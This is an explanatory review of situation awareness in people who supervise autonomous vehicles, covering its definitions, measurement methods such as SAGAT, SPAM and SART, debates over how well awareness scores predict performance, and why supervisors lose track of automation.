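# Situation awareness in people who supervise autonomous systems, and whether conversational updates and alerts can maintain it

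## What does situation awareness mean for someone supervising an autonomous system?

A person has situation awareness when they perceive what matters in a changing situation, understand what it means and anticipate what will happen next. Researchers in ergonomics, the study of how people work with machines and tools, took up the term in the late 1980s, at first mainly for pilots. It has since spread to air traffic control, medicine, process plants, the emergency services and sport. In *State-of-the-science review of Situation Awareness Models*, Stanton, Salmon and Walker count it among the most studied and most controversial topics in their discipline, and report that no definition is universally accepted.

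People who supervise robots, drones, ships or self-driving vehicles need situation awareness even though they seldom steer the machines they are responsible for. In this arrangement, usually called supervisory control, the operator sets goals for the machine, monitors it and intervenes when needed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examined supervisory control of underwater vehicles, which are still a good example because their operators can see so little.

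### A vehicle out of sight

An operator might send an uncrewed vehicle to survey the seabed around an oil platform. *Keep Me in the Loop* (Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, 2018) describes how such a mission runs with Neptune, SeeByte's autonomy software. The operator enters objectives, such as an area to search in a regular pattern and a suspected mine to revisit. The software works out a provisional track for each vehicle and draws it on a map. The operator accepts the tracks or moves objectives from one vehicle to another, then uploads the plan and releases the vehicles.

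From then on, the vehicle sends updates over an underwater acoustic link, which drops out and carries far less data than radio. The operator often cannot get all the information needed for an informed decision. Meanwhile, the vehicle may leave the provisional track that the operator accepted. It may switch to a different job because a current changes or its sensors detect something that becomes an extra objective.

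Mica Endsley, whose definition most of the field uses, divided situation awareness into three levels in 1988. The first is perceiving "the elements in the environment" within a given area and period, the second is understanding what they mean, and the third is "the projection of their status in the near future". The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research on people who work alongside AI systems, still starts from this definition.

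Suppose the latest report puts the vehicle's battery at 48%. Reading that number is perception. Comprehension means comparing it with the vehicle's progress. If the vehicle started with a full battery and has completed 40% of its mission, it has used 52% of its charge, so 48% is low for this stage. Projection means working out that, at the same rate, the battery will run out about 77% of the way through the mission, before the vehicle reaches its recovery point.

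The accuracy of that forecast depends on understanding why the battery drained faster. If the vehicle was pushing against a current that will be behind it on the way back, the straight-line estimate is too pessimistic, but if a battery cell is failing, the estimate may be too optimistic. The display shows the 48%, and the operator has to work out the cause and what it means for the return trip. Endsley (1995), in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, named attention and working memory as the critical limits on how much people can take in and interpret.

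The levels describe how deep awareness goes, and a separate question is what the operator needs to be aware of. The National Academies distinguish awareness of the environment, the wider system, each team member's tasks, and each member's performance or state. They add that goals and plans keep changing and have to stay aligned across the team. The underwater operator has roughly three things to track: the vehicle's surroundings, such as the current and whatever lies on the seabed; the mission, meaning which objectives the vehicle has finished, which remain, and when it is due back; and the autonomy itself, meaning the software's current goal and the reason for it.

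The last of these has no counterpart in an ordinary car or boat, which has no plans of its own. If the vehicle turns sharply off its track, its position shows the operator that it has turned, and the mission status shows that the survey is unfinished. Neither shows whether the vehicle has gone to inspect a newly detected object, is avoiding an exclusion zone or has a broken rudder. An operator who cannot tell a sensible detour from a fault may call off a mission that was going well. Robb and colleagues argue that autonomous systems should communicate their reasoning as well as their actions, partly to avoid such needless and costly aborts.

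### Neighbouring ideas

A mental model is an operator's general knowledge of how things work, for example that a strong current drains the battery faster. It is easy to confuse with situation awareness, which is the operator's understanding of a particular vehicle at the current moment, because operators use their mental model to gain situation awareness. They have the mental model before the mission begins and, in Endsley's account, use it to forecast what comes next.

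An operator needs attention to become aware of a situation, but attention doesn't guarantee awareness, because someone can look straight at "48%" without considering what it means. Workload is the mental effort that a task demands. The central thesis of *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* is that awareness takes active attention and inference, so maintaining it is part of a crew's workload. An easy shift therefore doesn't show that an operator is informed, because the operator may have stopped keeping track. Trust is an attitude towards the machine, and it can be high in someone who knows nothing about how the present mission is going.

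Performance can be a poor guide to situation awareness. Adams, Tenney and Pew wrote in 1995, in a passage reproduced in the review by Stanton and colleagues, that a pilot can have good awareness and still fly badly because of poor coordination, and that people using automation can perform well with very little awareness. The second point applies directly to supervisors. An operator who presses "recall" whenever a message recommends it may bring the vehicle home without knowing what was wrong. Knowing the situation, being able to look it up and responding correctly when told to are three separate abilities, and doing well at one is weak evidence of the others.

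### In the head or in the system

Endsley's model treats situation awareness as a product that one person holds in mind. Other theorists locate it elsewhere, and the disagreement matters most when an operator does not remember the battery level but could find it in two seconds.

Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied pilots and cockpit automation, described awareness in 1991 as knowledge integrated from repeated assessments of the situation. A few years later they called it "futile" to try to list the most important contents of awareness, because the meaning of any piece of data depends on the context. A battery at 48%, for example, is alarming early in a mission but not near the end. On this view, the value of a single look-up depends on whether the operator connects it with earlier ones, such as a reading of 71% half an hour before.

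Smith and Hancock (1995), in *Situation Awareness is Adaptive, Externally-directed Consciousness*, declined to define situation awareness as only knowledge or only process. They built on the psychologist Ulric Neisser's perceptual cycle, in which people's knowledge guides where they look and what they do, and what they find updates that knowledge and guides where they look next. Awareness arises from this interaction with the world, in pursuit of a goal set externally by the task. On this account, when an operator thinks "it has been fighting that current, I should check the battery" and then checks, both the thought and the check are part of the operator's awareness. The weakness is that if an operator's expectations give them no reason to check, they won't look.

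Chiappe, Strybel and Vu (2015), in *A Situated Approach to the Understanding of Dynamic Situations*, recognise two types of awareness. In the first, the operator stores the information in memory. In the second, the operator leaves it in the world, on a screen for instance, but remembers where it is and can reach it quickly. People store a general outline of the scene rather than a detailed picture, according to *A Situated Approach to Situation Awareness (SA)*, a summary from CSULB, the university behind the theory. Chiappe and his coauthors contrast their account with the three-level model, which they read as counting only what is in the head. Endsley has disputed much of this criticism, and in a 2015 review she attributed the objections to her model to misunderstandings of it.

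The most radical alternative is distributed situation awareness, which treats the whole system of people and machines as the thing that is aware. Stanton, Stewart and colleagues, in *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems*, illustrate it with a fire. A handheld gas analyser measures toxic fumes and compares them with a threshold. The firefighter carrying it reads the meter and decides to get out. The incident commander, who hasn't seen the reading, sees the firefighter pause in a doorway, correctly concludes that the crew is at risk and orders everyone back to the vehicles. Stanton and his coauthors argue that the information each party holds needs to be compatible, not identical, and that sharing everything with everyone may not be desirable. They also propose "meta-SA", knowledge of who or what holds a piece of information, so that each party can tell where to find it.

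By this standard, the 48% is part of the system's awareness as soon as it is in the mission database, whether or not the operator has seen it. The theory counts devices as aware at least in the sense that they hold information relevant to the context, though it sounds odd to call a gas analyser aware. This lets the theory describe failures that can't be attributed to a single person or device. The review by Stanton and colleagues applies it to the loss of Air France flight 447, where the aircraft's systems lacked the current airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew did not know why it had disconnected or which control inputs would help.

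The accounts that allow for looking things up seem right about everyday work, where nobody memorises the depths of four vehicles when a table shows them. But they rely on conditions that often fail during an underwater mission. The value in the database may be twenty minutes old because the link was down. Access may be slow just when several things go wrong at once. The operator also has to think of checking, and has no reason to if all seems well. A defender of distributed awareness could accept all of this and reply that the missing exchange between database and operator is exactly the fault to look for.

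The review concludes that individual models suit stable tasks with an accepted right answer and one person to study, and that systems models suit the rest. Supervising a vehicle has features of both kinds of task. But whether a message leaves an operator better informed is a question about a person, so Robb and colleagues started from Endsley's definition when they studied operators of underwater vehicles.

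### Is the concept circular?

Some critics would drop the concept altogether. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) criticized a family of ideas in the study of human error, using complacency about automation as their main example. They argued that these ideas replace one label with another instead of breaking a large notion into measurable parts, that no observation could prove them false, and that people apply them to situations they don't fit. They recommended paying less attention to inferred states of mind and more to the characteristics of human performance.

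In *Situation awareness*, which introduced a later round of the debate, Carsten and Vanderhaegen (2015) described how explaining errors by a lack of awareness becomes circular. The error is attributed to the person's lack of awareness, and the evidence for that lack is the error. In the underwater case, the operator let the battery run flat because they had lost track of the situation, but the evidence that they had lost track is that the battery ran flat, so the explanation adds no information about the event.

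Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that many experiments support the concepts of situation awareness, workload and trust. Researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiology and self-ratings, with computer models as a supplement. The three are distinct from performance, and claims about them can be shown to be false.

This reply answers the charge of circularity only where someone has measured awareness separately from performance. An accident report that infers lost awareness from the crash is still open to Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism. But if an experimenter pauses a simulated mission, asks the operator for the battery level, and only later records whether the operator calls the vehicle back in time, the two results are independent and sometimes disagree. Bogg (2022), in *Improving Human Autonomy Teaming Efficacy Through a Voice Communication Interface*, ran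 three experiments with simulated traffic control and found that people's performance and decisions improved while their scores on questions of this kind stayed strikingly low. Bogg took the mismatch as a reason to doubt the scoring method and perhaps the theory behind it. A circular concept would be unlikely to produce this mismatch, but the result raises the question of how much a supervisor needs to hold in mind.

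Dekker's 2015 objection to the term "situation awareness" was more moral than logical. He associated it with a culture that blames individuals and ignores the faults of the system around them. Endsley denied that the concept implies blame and defended it as a guide to better design. In *Broken components versus broken systems*, Salmon, Walker and Stanton accepted much of Dekker's case and used it to argue for the distributed view, which holds that systems, not people, lose awareness.

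### Alerts, updates and answers

To keep an operator informed, designers can have the system send messages, answer questions, or do both. An alert is an unprompted message or signal that something needs attention. An update is an unprompted, routine report of status or progress that requires no action. The system gives an answer only when the operator asks a question. A conversational interface is software that takes questions about a mission in ordinary language, by text or voice. It can deliver alerts, updates, and answers in one window, which makes them easy to confuse.

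A sample log from Robb and colleagues contains an update, an alert and an answer to a question. At 15:44 the software reports that the vehicle has reached its survey area. At 16:02 it alerts the operator that the battery is below 50%. About two minutes later the operator asks how the survey is going, and the software answers that it is 20% complete.

The operator has to interpret or use each of these messages differently. With an alert, someone has decided in advance that the battery level deserves attention, but the operator still has to work out whether 50% is too low at this point in the mission. Updates describe the mission as it unfolds, so an operator who follows them may notice when an expected event is late. Asking a question can be the fastest way to get a fact, but only if the operator already suspects that the fact is worth knowing.

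None of them guarantees comprehension or projection. In the same log, the operator asked at 15:56 when the mission would end, and the software gave 58 minutes, which is about 16:54. Yet the vehicle had needed some twenty minutes for the first fifth of its survey. At that pace, the survey alone would last until about 17:25, and the plan also included two objects to revisit. The log is an illustration with a few faulty timestamps, so the mismatch doesn't prove anything about the real software. But an operator would have to compare one update and two answers to notice it.

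## How is situation awareness measured, and what do the scores show?

To find out whether the operator had noticed that mismatch, an experimenter could stop a simulated mission, blank the screens and ask when the survey would finish. The experimenter could also leave the screens on and time the answer, or wait until the end and ask the operator how well they had understood the mission. These are roughly the SAGAT, SPAM and SART methods, in that order, and an interface can score well on one and badly on another. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, counted 38 tools, including ratings by observers and recordings of heart rate and eye movements.

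### Freezing the task: SAGAT

Endsley devised SAGAT, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, to test the three levels of awareness directly. The experimenter first lists the operator's goals, the decisions each goal involves and the facts each decision depends on. For the underwater vehicle, one goal is to recover it, one decision is whether to cut the survey short, and the relevant facts include the battery level, the current and the distance to the recovery point. The experimenter then turns these facts into questions. "What is the battery level?" tests perception, "Has the vehicle used more charge than planned for this stage?" tests comprehension, and "Will it reach the recovery point on its remaining charge?" tests projection.

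After some practice, the operator runs a mission in a simulator, which freezes without warning. The screens go blank, the operator answers questions from memory, and the mission resumes. The experimenter then marks the answers against the simulator's record of the moment it froze or, for questions that call for judgement, against the answers of an expert who had all the information. The experimenter has to decide in advance how close an answer must be to count as correct. If the battery was at 48%, for example, 50% might be accepted but 70% would not.

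*Measuring Situation Awareness* recommends three to five practice trials, no freeze in the first three minutes, then at least two or three freezes at random times, three to six minutes apart. Each freeze should last no more than two minutes and include about 10 to 15 questions. Random timing prevents operators from preparing for a freeze, and varied questions prevent them from studying only the numbers they expect to be asked about. Experimenters should also score the three levels separately.

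An experiment with a robot dog shows why the separate scores matter. Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026), in *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?*, had 30 people walk through an obstacle course while the robot scouted ahead for places that needed their attention. Half followed the robot on a phone map, and the other half saw the same information through augmented-reality glasses, which overlay graphics on the wearer's view. Three times, the researchers stopped the robot, blanked the glasses and asked six questions, three about the robot and three about the surroundings.

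The glasses helped people perceive the robot, but the difference was statistically significant only at the first freeze. At that point, 13 of the 15 people wearing them knew where the robot was relative to themselves, compared with 7 of the 15 using the phone. The people wearing glasses were no better at working out what the robot's movements meant or where it would go next. When the questions concerned their surroundings, they were no better at any of the three levels. The freezes came at fixed points in the course, which departs from the standard procedure.

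The main objection to SAGAT is that it tests whether people remember information, when their job may only require them to be able to look it up. Air traffic controllers sometimes do surprisingly badly on SAGAT questions about information that they can normally see. Bogg, whose participants also scored low, recommended judging awareness by people's decisions instead. Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, found no relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory, which is evidence against the idea that SAGAT merely picks out people with good memories. But it doesn't show whether someone who got the battery level wrong could have found it in two seconds.

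The freezes might also change the awareness they are meant to measure. Sarter and Woods argued in 1995 that stopping a simulation disturbs the operator's thinking, and that the questions act as cues to what is worth remembering. Endsley found 11 studies that had checked whether freezes harmed performance or workload, and none reported any harm. This is reassuring about the interruption but less so about the cues, because an operator who has just had to guess the battery level will probably watch it from then on. The method also requires a simulation, because a real vehicle in a current can't be paused.

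### Asking while the displays stay on: SPAM

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), people answer questions while the task keeps running and the displays stay visible. Knowing where to find a fact counts as part of awareness, so the speed of a correct answer matters more than the number of correct answers. *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance* (Durso, Hackworth and colleagues, 1999) compared SPAM with SAGAT and SART in 12 air traffic control instructors, who each handled several half-hour simulations.

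In the SPAM simulation, an experimenter telephoned the controller, asked a question with two possible answers, such as which of two aircraft was lower, and timed the reply. Controllers took almost 10 seconds to pick up the phone and about 4 more to answer the question. They made few mistakes, especially about the present situation, as expected when the answer is on the screen. In the SAGAT simulation, they had to turn away from the radar display before answering similar questions, and they got fewer right.

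SPAM suits accounts of awareness that allow operators to look things up, but it can't easily distinguish an informed operator from a good display. An operator who hasn't been paying attention can still answer a question about the battery quickly if the display shows the number in large type. A conversational interface makes this problem worse, because the operator could pass the question to the software and read out its reply. A fast answer therefore shows that the operator could get the information easily, but not that they would have thought to look for it without being asked.

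SPAM can also have side effects, even though the task keeps running, because the operator has to answer questions while supervising. Of the 15 SPAM studies that Endsley examined for side effects, 6 reported worse performance or higher workload. Operators can also wait to answer the phone until they are less busy, so their answers may reflect their awareness at quiet moments but not at busy ones.

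### Asking people to rate themselves: SART

With SART, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, the operator finishes the task and then fills in a questionnaire. The ten-item version has three groups of ratings, which Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, set out as follows:

- Demand (three items): how unstable, complex and variable the situation was.
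- Supply (four items): how alert the operator was, how well they concentrated, how they divided their attention, and how much mental capacity they had to spare.
- Understanding (three items): how much information they had, how good it was, and how familiar the situation was.

The overall score is:

SART = Understanding − (Demand − Supply)

If an operator's ratings add up to 15 for understanding, 12 for demand and 20 for supply, the score is 15 − (12 − 20) = 23.

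If each item runs from 1 to 7, understanding and demand can each total 3 to 21, and supply 4 to 28. The lowest possible score is 3 − (21 − 4) = −14, and the highest is 21 − (3 − 28) = 46. Wang and colleagues instead had people rate each item from 1 to 10, which widens the range to −23 to 67. A score of 23 is a little over 60% of the way up the first range but about halfway up the second, so scores from different studies aren't comparable unless the scales match.

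The formula can also give very different experiences the same score. An operator who rates understanding at only 9, demand at 8 and supply at 22 also scores 23. If a new interface takes over some of the work and lowers the first operator's demand rating from 12 to 6, the score rises to 29, even though the operator understands the mission no better.

This makes SART hard to separate from workload. Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, time pressure, effort and similar factors. In a study of vibrating vests for people monitoring vehicles, Wang and colleagues found that workload scores on this questionnaire rose with SART demand in all six conditions, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.90. They also cite an analysis of ratings by control-room operators in which SART's demand and supply grouped with the workload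 items, but understanding did not. So understanding is the part of SART closest to what most people mean by awareness, and is worth examining separately.

Even that part records only how aware someone felt. An operator who never noticed the current has no reason to give a low rating, and one whose mission happened to end well may rate their awareness too highly. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that most studies comparing SART with question-based scores found no significant correlation between them. In the robot-dog experiment, glasses users were somewhat more confident than phone users that they would notice unexpected changes around them, averaging 3.0 out of 5 against about 2.5. The difference could be due to chance, and there was no sign in the glasses users' answers about their surroundings that the extra confidence was justified.

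Self-ratings take a couple of minutes, don't interrupt the task, and work after real missions as well as simulated ones. They also capture operators' confidence, which matters because an operator who wrongly feels well informed is less likely to check. Confidence ratings are informative when they can be compared with an objective score.

### Do people with better scores perform better?

Endsley's review is the most extensive defence of the objective measures. Across 152 studies, SAGAT detected the difference in awareness that researchers expected, for instance between two displays, 85.5% of the time. In the 64 studies that followed the recommended procedure, it did so 94% of the time. SPAM detected the expected difference 64% of the time. The review also reported that awareness scores predicted performance, with average correlations of about 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM. A correlation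 of 0.46 would mean that awareness scores account for about a fifth of the variation in performance.

Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, objected to how the review calculated those correlations. Endsley had averaged only the results that were statistically significant or nearly so. She also scored each study for predictiveness, and gave it the full score if any one of its correlations was significant. The typical study had 24 participants and reported three correlations. If the true correlation were 0.29, a study of that size would have a 41% chance of finding a significant correlation in a single test, but about a 79% chance of finding at least one in three independent tests.

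Bakdash and colleagues put back the results that the averages had left out, which gave them 241 correlations between awareness scores and performance from 38 of the same papers. The mean correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.29. An individual true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.19 to 0.66, so in some settings people with better awareness scores may perform slightly worse. Even 0.29 may be too high, because 14 papers tested another 139 correlations without reporting them in detail.

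Endsley justified the selection by saying that not all awareness is relevant to every measure of performance. This is true, since knowing the vehicle's depth won't help an operator judge the battery. But researchers have to decide which facts are relevant before seeing the results, because otherwise they can dismiss any failed prediction as irrelevant. The critique is persuasive on this point. It deals mainly with prediction, though, and weakens the finding that SAGAT can detect differences between displays less, although Bakdash and his coauthors suspect that a similar way of counting inflated those percentages too.

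A broader 2022 meta-analysis by Bakdash and five coauthors covered ten measures of awareness and 678 correlations between awareness and performance from 77 papers. The mean correlation was 0.26, which corresponds to about 7% of the variation in performance, and the plausible range was −0.15 to 0.60. They concluded that improving awareness may not meaningfully improve performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a synthesis of 87 studies, again found a moderate positive association, which varied with the circumstances.

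Some of the spread may come from combining different kinds of awareness. Durso and colleagues counted the control actions still outstanding at the end of each simulation, with fewer meaning more efficient control. Controllers who answered more SAGAT questions about the future correctly had fewer actions left, while those who did better on questions about the present had more. Four controllers who did well only on questions about the present averaged 24 remaining actions, and two who did well only on questions about the future averaged 8. A combined score would have hidden this pattern, but the results need repeating because the study tested 12 people and used a lenient statistical threshold.

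In a separate simulation in the same experiment, the researchers planted errors, such as a pilot reporting the wrong altitude. Controllers working alone noticed only half of them, and none of SAGAT, SPAM or SART predicted how many each controller would catch.

Awareness can matter to a supervisor even when awareness scores correlate only weakly with performance. If everyone in an experiment obeys a correct alert, the correlation will be close to zero, and informed and uninformed operators would perform differently only when the alert was wrong or never came. But given the weak correlations, a higher awareness score can't be treated as proof of safer supervision.

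### Checking a claim that an interface "improves situation awareness"

Military buyers often require new equipment to maintain or improve situation awareness, but *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Mantua, 2023) points out that there is no standard way to measure it. A claim that equipment meets the requirement could therefore rest on any of the methods above, or on none of them.

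The first thing to check is what the new interface was compared with. If one group gets a map and the other gets the same map plus a stream of messages, any gain may come from the extra information rather than the conversational format. Qu and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the phone and the glasses the same content. A similar test of a chat assistant would give the comparison group the same facts at the same times, perhaps in a table or a plain event log.

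What operators can see while they answer matters just as much. If a chat window's written history stays open during the questions, a high score may only mean that operators can look up the answers. That access is useful, and for some jobs it is enough, but it doesn't show that operators retained anything from the messages. To test retention, the experimenter has to hide the history along with the other displays.

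For self-ratings, the separate scores for understanding, demand and supply are more informative than the total. If the total rises entirely because demand fell, the task felt easier. For objective questions, it matters which level of situation awareness improved, because an interface that announces the battery charge will help people recall it but may not help them predict what happens next.

Finally, the tasks in these studies are short. The vehicles in the vest study had been moving for only about ten seconds when the hazards began, and the people following the robot dog spent less than a minute and a half, on average, walking between the first four stations. Even a half-hour simulation is short compared with a survey that takes all afternoon. Participants in a SAGAT study also have a reason to keep track of the situation, because they know that another freeze may be only minutes away.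 An operator in the third quiet hour of a real mission doesn't have that reason.

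## Why do supervisors lose track of an autonomous system?

An operator is out of the loop when they have lost track of an automated process and are slow to detect or correct a problem. The loop is the cycle of observing, deciding and acting through which a person controls a machine, and supervisory control removes the person from most of it. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) attributed missed changes, too much trust in the computer, lost awareness and fading manual skills to this removal. Operators can lose track for several reasons, so a message that addresses one cause may not help with another.

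### Watching instead of acting

Someone who steers an underwater vehicle by hand notices a current straight away, because they have to correct the vehicle's drift. When software makes the correction, the operator sees at most a small kink in a line on a map. People also remember what they came up with themselves better than what they only read, which psychologists call the generation effect. An operator will probably remember dropping the last search area if they made the decision themselves, but may not if they clicked "accept" on the software's suggestion.

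Declining vigilance is a separate problem. Even an operator who wants to pay attention and has nothing else to do may get worse at spotting rare events as a watch goes on. Kaber and Endsley link such lapses to prolonged monitoring, but their ten-minute trials were too short to test the idea, so four-hour experiments on boredom are more informative.

Operators can also be fully alert but busy with something else. *Buzz Buzz* (Pandey, 2021) lists reading, texting, watching videos and playing games among the things drivers may do while a car drives itself, and cites a review that attributes this to monotony, boredom and the passive nature of supervising. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on how much drivers look away as mixed, with only some studies showing a marked increase in glances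 off the road. Checking a very reliable vehicle every minute wastes time, so looking away is over-reliance only when the operator checks less than the vehicle's reliability calls for.

### What the automation hides

The better automation compensates for a fault, the harder the fault is for an operator to notice. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose engine gradually failed while the autopilot compensated, so the pilot didn't notice. Once the autopilot stopped compensating, the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. Something similar could happen with an underwater vehicle. If a thruster weakens and the software increases power to maintain speed, the track on the map looks normal, and the only symptom is that the battery drains too fast.

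Supervisors can also miss a problem when an alert fails to sound. In 1987 the crew of a Northwest Airlines jet tried to take off from Detroit with the wrong setting for the flaps and slats, the movable wing surfaces that provide extra lift. They relied on a warning system to alert them and didn't check for themselves, but the system had failed. The crash killed all but one of the people on board.

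Automation can also mislead people when nothing is broken. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, uses aviation cases to argue that displays need to convey what automation is doing even when it "performs as designed". An underwater vehicle that leaves its survey to inspect a new object is performing as designed, and the map may clearly show the detour. But an operator who hasn't noticed it will interpret new data to fit the old plan. A drop in speed then looks like a stronger current, when the vehicle has slowed down to examine the object.

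### What distance adds

Remote operators depend on what the vehicle can send, and some of it is out of date by the time they read it. If the battery falls from 71% to 48% in half an hour and the link then drops out for twenty minutes, the screen still shows 48%, but at the same rate of use the actual charge is about 33%. A vehicle travelling at 1.5 metres per second could by then be anywhere within 1.8 kilometres of its last position on the map. Sparse reports also make trends hard to see, because an operator with two readings half an hour apart can't tell whether the drain was steady or began five minutes before the second reading.

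Silence is also ambiguous because it may mean that nothing has happened, that the link is down or that the vehicle has lost power. And a remote operator can't hear the motor change pitch or feel the vehicle tilt.

Even with a working display, operators have to reconstruct a three-dimensional scene from flat images. Wang and colleagues had 18 people monitor simulated vehicles through camera feeds. Hazards could come from eight positions around a ground vehicle, or from 14 positions at three altitudes around a drone. On SART, a self-rating scale rather than a test, people using only the screens rated their understanding at 4.3 out of 10 for the drone and 5.0 for the ground vehicle. Adding a vest that vibrated to show where each hazard was coming from raised the drone rating to 5.1.

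### Ten ways to divide the work

If operators lose track because they have stopped acting, giving some of the work back to them should help. Endsley and Kaber (1999) tested this in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. They split control into four jobs: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. They assigned each job to the person, the computer or both, in ten combinations ranging from manual control to full automation.

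Thirty students used a simulation in which boxes of different colours and sizes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. They were rewarded for eliminating boxes and penalised for letting them reach the centre, and there were always too many to eliminate them all. In two of the ten-minute trials, the automation cut out three times, and the student had to take over for a minute. In another two, the experimenters froze the simulation three times and asked SAGAT questions.

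Students dealt with the most boxes when they made the decisions and the computer carried them out, alone or with the student's help. But they were slower to regain control after a failure if they had been queueing boxes for the computer. Kaber and Endsley, who describe the same experiment, suggest that these students were concentrating on future boxes and overlooking what was happening at the time.

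Doing more of the task themselves did not improve students' awareness scores. Only comprehension differed between the combinations, and it was better when students didn't have to select the strategy. They understood the task's priorities and progress better under full automation than under manual control, perhaps because they had more time to look at the screen.

An operator can understand how a mission is going and still be badly placed to take it over. In one combination, the student and computer generated options together, and the computer then chose one and carried it out. Comprehension was relatively good, but recovery from failures was relatively poor.

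### Does more automation mean less awareness?

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of a given job or took on later stages of the work. The stages, in order, were gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The pattern they found is known as the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) explain in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that more automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but it lowers awareness and makes performance worse when the automation fails.

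The evidence is strongest for routine performance, which had an average rank correlation of 0.51 with the degree of automation across 16 experiments. The average correlation was −0.34 for performance after a failure, across nine experiments, and −0.29 for awareness, across eleven. Of those eleven, five found less awareness with more automation, four found no effect, and two, including Endsley and Kaber's, found more. Performance after a failure fell most steeply when the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions, with a correlation of −0.90. However, at most three of the six experiments behind that comparison measured performance after a failure.

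The awareness figure also needs care because it averages evidence that people knew less with evidence that they responded wrongly. Besides SAGAT scores and questionnaires, Onnasch and her coauthors counted certain errors as signs of lost awareness, such as missing a problem that the automation had failed to flag. Critics of the concept object to this circular reasoning.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the lumberjack effect in licensed nuclear operating crews. The crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scope control-room simulator, with different amounts of help from a computerised procedure system. The crews' situation awareness increased with automation, and the researchers found no effect on workload or on performance during failures.

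Jamieson and Skraaning had already found little sign of the effect when they reanalysed older control-room studies in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018). In one study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% of reactor power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. Experts identified 17 moments when a crew had probably been out of the loop, but Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that performance had not dropped as expected. They also pointed out that three experiments in the meta-analysis, all with air traffic controllers or military personnel, had found no effect on awareness, although one had only six participants.

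Wickens and colleagues replied that the 2020 experiment wasn't a proper test. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the support system itself, but in the experiment a valve failed while the procedure system kept working and could still help the crew. The awareness measure asked operators which plant readings were important, not what the readings were, and someone can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The experiment also had only eight crews, and the operators' own ratings of out-of-the-loop problems did follow the lumberjack pattern.

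These objections mean the experiment can't rule out the effect in control rooms, but they don't show that it occurs there. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so results from simple tasks may not carry over. Professional crews also train for failures, check each other's work and learn when their automation is likely to perform poorly, whereas laboratory participants usually face failures at random and can learn only how often they happen.

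Another possible explanation is that automation frees attention, and awareness depends on where that attention goes. The students in Endsley and Kaber's study had only the boxes to look at, so they could use the extra time to understand the task better. A driver with a phone may use that time to read messages. This would explain why awareness sometimes rises with automation, but Onnasch and her coauthors found no sign that the number of tasks made a difference, though they had few studies to compare.

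Supervisors of underwater vehicles can face either kind of failure. If a thruster breaks and the software reports it correctly, the operator is in much the same position as the nuclear crews. But if the software gets the battery's state wrong and reports no problem, the operator has lost the support they were relying on, and the lumberjack effect better describes their situation.

### Taking back control

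Losing track would matter less if operators could catch up quickly. Researchers have studied this in self-driving cars, which issue a takeover request when they reach a situation they can't handle. Researchers can easily measure how long a driver takes to resume control, but a driver with both hands on the wheel may still not know which cars are nearby, how fast they are moving or why the car issued the request. At 100 km/h, the car travels 28 metres each second while the driver finds out.

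How fast drivers take over and how well they do it can also vary separately. In a 2016 experiment by Gold and colleagues, which Pandey summarises, traffic made takeovers slower and worse. Giving drivers a verbal task had no effect on how long they took, but had small effects on the quality of the takeover. So a quick takeover doesn't prove that a driver has understood the traffic. To measure how long understanding takes, an experimenter would have to ask drivers about the surrounding cars at different intervals after the takeover request, such as five, ten and twenty seconds.

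Operators of remote vehicles may need longer because they have to wait for data. If an underwater vehicle reports every five minutes, an operator who needs two new readings to tell whether the battery is draining faster must wait at least five minutes between them.

### Which causes can a message remedy?

Messages are most useful when they report something that the operator can't easily see. "Thruster 2 is using 30% more power than usual to maintain speed" would reveal a fault that the automation was masking. "Leaving the survey to inspect a new object, back in ten minutes" would correct an outdated idea of the plan. But the software can report only the problems it detects, and a broken warning system can't report its own failure.

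When the link is poor, messages can't supply data that hasn't arrived, but they can show how old each reading is. Software at the operator's end can also report that it has received nothing for twenty minutes, so that the operator doesn't assume that silence means all is well.

A message can also reach someone who is busy with another task. Pandey had people play the game Fruit Ninja in a simulated self-driving car, and gave some of them vibration cues about road and traffic conditions. Those who received cues answered more awareness questions correctly, seemed to play just as well, and looked up at the road less often. Looking up less is efficient if the cues cover everything that matters, but it gives people fewer chances to notice a hazard that triggers no cue.

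It is less clear that messages can counter declining vigilance. An alert may rouse an operator late in a long watch, but routine updates are one more thing to monitor, and the operator may stop reading them.

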